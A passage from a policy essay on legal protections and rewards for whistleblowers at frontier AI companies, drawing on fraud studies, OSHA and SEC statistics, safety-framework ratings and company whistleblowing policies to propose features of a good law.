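Employers are more persuasive when they argue that whistleblower law should be general. New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act protect some AI workers whom SB 53 leaves out, and neither required legislators to define a frontier model. But this argument supports better general laws, which many states don't have. AI workers also can't count on the federal protections for government staff. Bommasani and colleagues point out that public employees usually have stronger protection than private ones, although private companies build most foundation models.

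Another advantage of an AI law is publicity. LawAI expects that some employees who are already protected would come forward only after reading about a new law that plainly covered them.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best figures on how much insiders contribute to exposing wrongdoing come from finance. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with investor lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and excluded those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed the fraud.

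Employees had revealed the fraud in 17% of cases, compared with 13% each for journalists and industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees learn about a fraud through their normal work, while outsiders have to go looking for it. Safety testers at AI companies likewise learn about risks through their normal work.

Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference persisted when the researchers controlled for other features of the industries. Health care companies receive much of their revenue from the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) reported that these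 rewards had not increased frivolous suits.

The study found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections had any effect. This was a weak test, because the sample ended only two years after Congress passed the act. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a ban on retaliation would bring many people forward, especially since the same study found that money did.

These results apply only in part to AI. The sample included only frauds that had come to light, so the study can't show how often insiders kept quiet and nobody found out. Fraud also leaves evidence outside the company, in its accounts and eventually in its share price, and investors and journalists have reasons to look for it. A model that could help someone make a weapon may leave no such evidence until someone uses it. Insiders should therefore matter more in AI than in finance. But they will also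 find it harder to prove their case, because a tester may have only a forecast that many colleagues dispute, rather than a document such as a false invoice.

### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 30 cases drawn at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud was the most common subject, followed by safety violations.

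Of the 30 whistleblowers, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% were unjustly fired. These figures are ranges because the sources for some cases were unclear. About half suffered career damage. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and only 27% had a financial motive. But just four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% figure is little evidence of whether rewards work.

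At least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation before they reported, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. The law can reduce the fear of retaliation by protecting jobs, but it can reduce the doubt only if someone has the power and staff to follow up on reports.

As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample is small and consists of famous people whose disclosures succeeded. It leaves out anyone who gave up early or lost a job without making the news, so the 57–67% is not the chance that an ordinary whistleblower will suffer retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found something similar in their own sample, where 82% of the named employees said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. But those were allegations, and in 45% of the employee cases the whistleblowers had not identified themselves.

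One of the 30 people is David Lochridge, whose case is closer to frontier AI than any accounting fraud is. He was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which built the Titan submersible. In 2018 he warned that the company had not properly tested the hull, and OceanGate fired him. He complained to OSHA, and the company sued him for revealing confidential information. He settled and withdrew his complaint before OSHA reached a decision. In June 2023 the hull imploded and killed five people.

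Lochridge reported inadequate tests of a new technology years before anyone was hurt, and Titan operated outside the usual system for certifying vessels. He could rely on a law against retaliation, but it didn't help him enough to keep his complaint going against a company with more money, and no authority stopped the dives.

### What happens to retaliation complaints

Lochridge's complaint went to OSHA, which would also handle AI workers' cases under Senator Grassley's bill. OSHA's published statistics show how such complaints usually end. The table combines OSHA's two settlement categories. The nuclear column covers six years because nuclear complaints are rare.

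| Outcome | All federal laws, 2023 | Trucking, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2023 | Nuclear, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 23 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Settled | 868 | 83 | 17 | 43 |
| Dismissed | 2,154 | 212 | 73 | 91 |
| Withdrawn | 562 | 32 | 10 | 17 |
| Worker moved the case to court | 42 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 3,649 | 333 | 114 | 159 |

OSHA found for the worker in fewer than 1% of the whistleblower cases it closed in 2023. It dismissed 59%, and 24% ended in a settlement. The trucking law has a burden of proof that favours workers, but no driver or mechanic won a finding under it that year.

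These numbers understate how well the law protects workers. Employers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, so many of the strongest complaints never reach a finding. Some of the dismissed complaints were probably late or came from workers whom the law didn't cover. The statistics also omit cases where a manager decides not to fire someone because it would be illegal. But they don't show how much workers received in settlements, and some may have accepted very little.

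AI whistleblower cases would go to OSHA, which is already short-staffed. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. OSHA opened 3,352 cases in 2025, or about 29 per employee, up from about 22 in 2023. The Labor Department has proposed moving 38 of these employees to a new office that would handle every whistleblower law except the one on workplace safety.

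An investigator there, who might also handle trucking cases, would presumably have to decide whether a tester had reasonable grounds to think a model was dangerous. AI workers would probably often need the route to federal court that Grassley's bill provides.

### The SEC's awards and the $2 million problem

The SEC pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. That year the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. It received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those 12,000, it made about one award for every 300 tips, though most awards were for tips from earlier years.

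In fiscal year 2024, the SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, two of whom shared about $98 million, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Beri and Baker credit the SEC's whistleblower programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That figure overstates the effect of the awards, because the SEC would have discovered some of the violations anyway, but the awards probably had some effect.

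If the programme were copied for AI, the penalties could be too small to fund awards that match what insiders risk losing. Suppose a researcher at a large developer in California learns that her company has skipped a test promised in its framework and, like Kokotajlo, she has about $2 million in equity at risk. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so an award of 10 to 30% of that maximum would give her between $100,000 and $300,000, at most 15% of what she could lose.

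Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the attorney general sues, wins the maximum and collects the money. An insider who thought there was an even chance of that would value the award at half as much when deciding whether to report. Under the SEC's rules, she would receive nothing, because the penalty has to be *more* than $1 million.

| Penalty | Example | Award at 10–30% | Share of $2 million in equity |
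|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $100,000–$300,000 | 5–15% |
| $3 million | Maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $300,000–$900,000 | 15–45% |
| $10 million | One day of ignoring a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act | $1 million–$3 million | 50–150% |
| $20 million | Hypothetical | $2 million–$6 million | 100–300% |

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the penalty unless penalties are large enough for a smaller share to suffice. But they also explain that the award must stay below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and her company could arrange a violation, pay the fine and share the profit. A $1 million penalty would therefore limit the award to less than half of the researcher's equity.

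A legislature that wants SEC-style awards therefore has to raise the penalties first. The maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have started at about $10 million. The EU's fines are already large enough, but EU law provides no awards. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

Higher penalties still wouldn't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no penalty to share. Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalty could also reward waiting, since a violation usually costs a company more once it has hurt people. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal year 2025. A delay of a few weeks could matter much more in AI than in most fraud cases.

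Protecting the researcher's equity would be simpler. A law could bar companies from canceling or withholding equity, or from excluding someone from a share sale, because of a protected report, and it could require courts to compensate the researcher for the full value of what she lost. This protection would work whether or not the company had broken another law, and it wouldn't pay anyone to exaggerate a danger. It should come before awards. A small fixed award, paid from a public fund when a report leads to a correction, might then be worth trying. Beri and Baker note that experiments conflict on whether payment weakens people's moral motives, which is some reason to start small.

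### Protection without duties

A ban on retaliation is less useful if developers have no rules that employees can report them for breaking. SB 53 tries to solve this by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

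The scores compare new policies with a demanding ideal, and they measure what companies wrote, not necessarily what they do. But the wording matters greatly to a whistleblower. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to establish whether a company has kept its word.

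Companies could write clearer promises. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A law could require every company to adopt some of those practices, or let a regulator set minimum standards, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Whistleblower protection has some value even without substantive duties on developers. If a tester can warn an official about a danger that breaks no law and keep her job, the official can question the company, alert other agencies or ask the legislature for new powers. Several warnings might also show legislators which duties are missing. But an official who can only ask questions may not be able to stop a release, and employees who expect nothing to happen have little reason to take the risk. If legislators could pass only one, substantive duties would probably reduce danger more than whistleblower protection.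 They rarely face that choice, since a whistleblower clause adds little to the cost of a safety law.

### Company policies as an alternative

Companies can protect their staff without waiting for legislation, and a company policy can cover more concerns than most statutes, as OpenAI's does.

AI companies' whistleblowing policies looked poor in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI 3.56, Anthropic and Meta 2.44 each, xAI 2.32, Google DeepMind 1.54, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI zero. ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, scored 8.35 on the same scale.

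Some of the low scores reflect secrecy. Anthropic received zero for how easily people could find its policy, while OpenAI and Meta received 8. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic still had no public policy four months later but said it planned to share more soon. It had privately told the institute about protections against retaliation. In the institute's survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to its policy, while other companies answered that theirs weren't public. Job applicants and contractors can't check how good an unpublished policy is.

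AIWI has campaigned for companies to publish their policies. It rates companies only on transparency, because it can't judge a system it hasn't seen. The Information reported that one company, which it didn't name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

Publishing a whistleblowing policy doesn't solve the problem of who investigates reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that reports at OpenAI went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the employee sued. It added that most staff could lose large future payouts if OpenAI dismissed them, so a general promise might not reassure them. OpenAI has since revised its policy. The researchers it dismissed in 2026 worked under the revised version, but there isn't enough public information to tell whether the policy failed them.

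A company can also withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Those commitments didn't concern whistleblowers, but a company can drop a voluntary whistleblowing policy just as easily.

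Internal policies are still useful because most people raise a concern inside the company first, and a manager can fix a problem faster than a court can. A statute could require companies to publish and follow their whistleblowing policies, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. Employees could then enforce promises that went further than the statute. Companies might respond by promising less, so the statute would need to set a minimum.

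### What a good law would include

A law that protects only reports of violations misses too many dangers, and one that lists specific catastrophes also misses some. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides excellent advice on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks, which SB 53's list doesn't cover no matter how many people might die. Grassley's bill has a better standard, "substantial and specific danger". But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that even this may be difficult to prove, because experts disagree so much about AI risk. It mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely.

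That wording would help the tester who thought one week was too short to examine GPT-4o. She wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous, only that inadequate testing made a disaster more likely. Taken literally, the wording might protect almost any disclosure about safety, even one that gave a newspaper the model's design. Legislators could reasonably apply it only to reports made through a secure government channel and keep the stricter standard for other recipients. A simpler alternative is to list inadequate testing and monitoring in the statute as things employees can report.

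Frontier developers hire outsiders specifically to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so contractors there are unusually likely to find some, even though at least 90% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were employees of the organization they reported. The law should forbid developers to cancel contracts with individuals or evaluation firms because of a protected report. Compensation could be limited to lost fees, which would address some of the concern about cost.

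Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management. If the law or the company has appointed an evaluator, it makes little sense to let the company punish an employee for answering the evaluator's questions truthfully. The law could protect those answers while letting the company keep a short written list of secrets excluded from this protection, which employees could still disclose to the government.

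LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline as a secure channel for reports, and notes that companies would worry less about their secrets if this were the only protected route. Protecting only that route goes too far unless the office has to act, because an employee whose report was ignored would have no other protected way to report the risk. The EU's approach is better because it protects people who use other routes when the authorities miss a deadline.

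Some information is too sensitive to send through a website. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that employees report in person at a physically secure building. Every employee would go, and for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who has reported something. The proposal is meant for treaties between governments, and the paper says it would be impractical for companies with 100,000 employees. It might be feasible for a safety team of 50. Most reports wouldn't need this, and for those that do, an agency could use the precautions that Homewood and colleagues recommend for reviewers, such as supervised reading rooms and a record of who has opened each file.

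Anonymity helps whistleblowers, but a law shouldn't depend on it to protect them. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, only four sought anonymity, and two of those had their identities exposed.

Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has had only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An office handling AI whistleblower reports would receive far fewer, but it would need staff who could read a test log and judge whether the tester's concern was valid. Without them, it would tend to ignore serious reports or trouble companies over mistaken ones. If several states receive reports, they could share these specialists, since few specialists would want to work for a state attorney general at a fraction of an AI company's salary.

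Beri and Baker also want the office to advise people before they report, including on whether they have reasonable cause. Stress will make it hard for many of them to work this out alone. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies, half of whom had suffered stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. The advisers should be separate from the investigators, so that people can ask questions without starting a case. The advisers could, for example, tell a tester in San Francisco which state's attorney general to write to.
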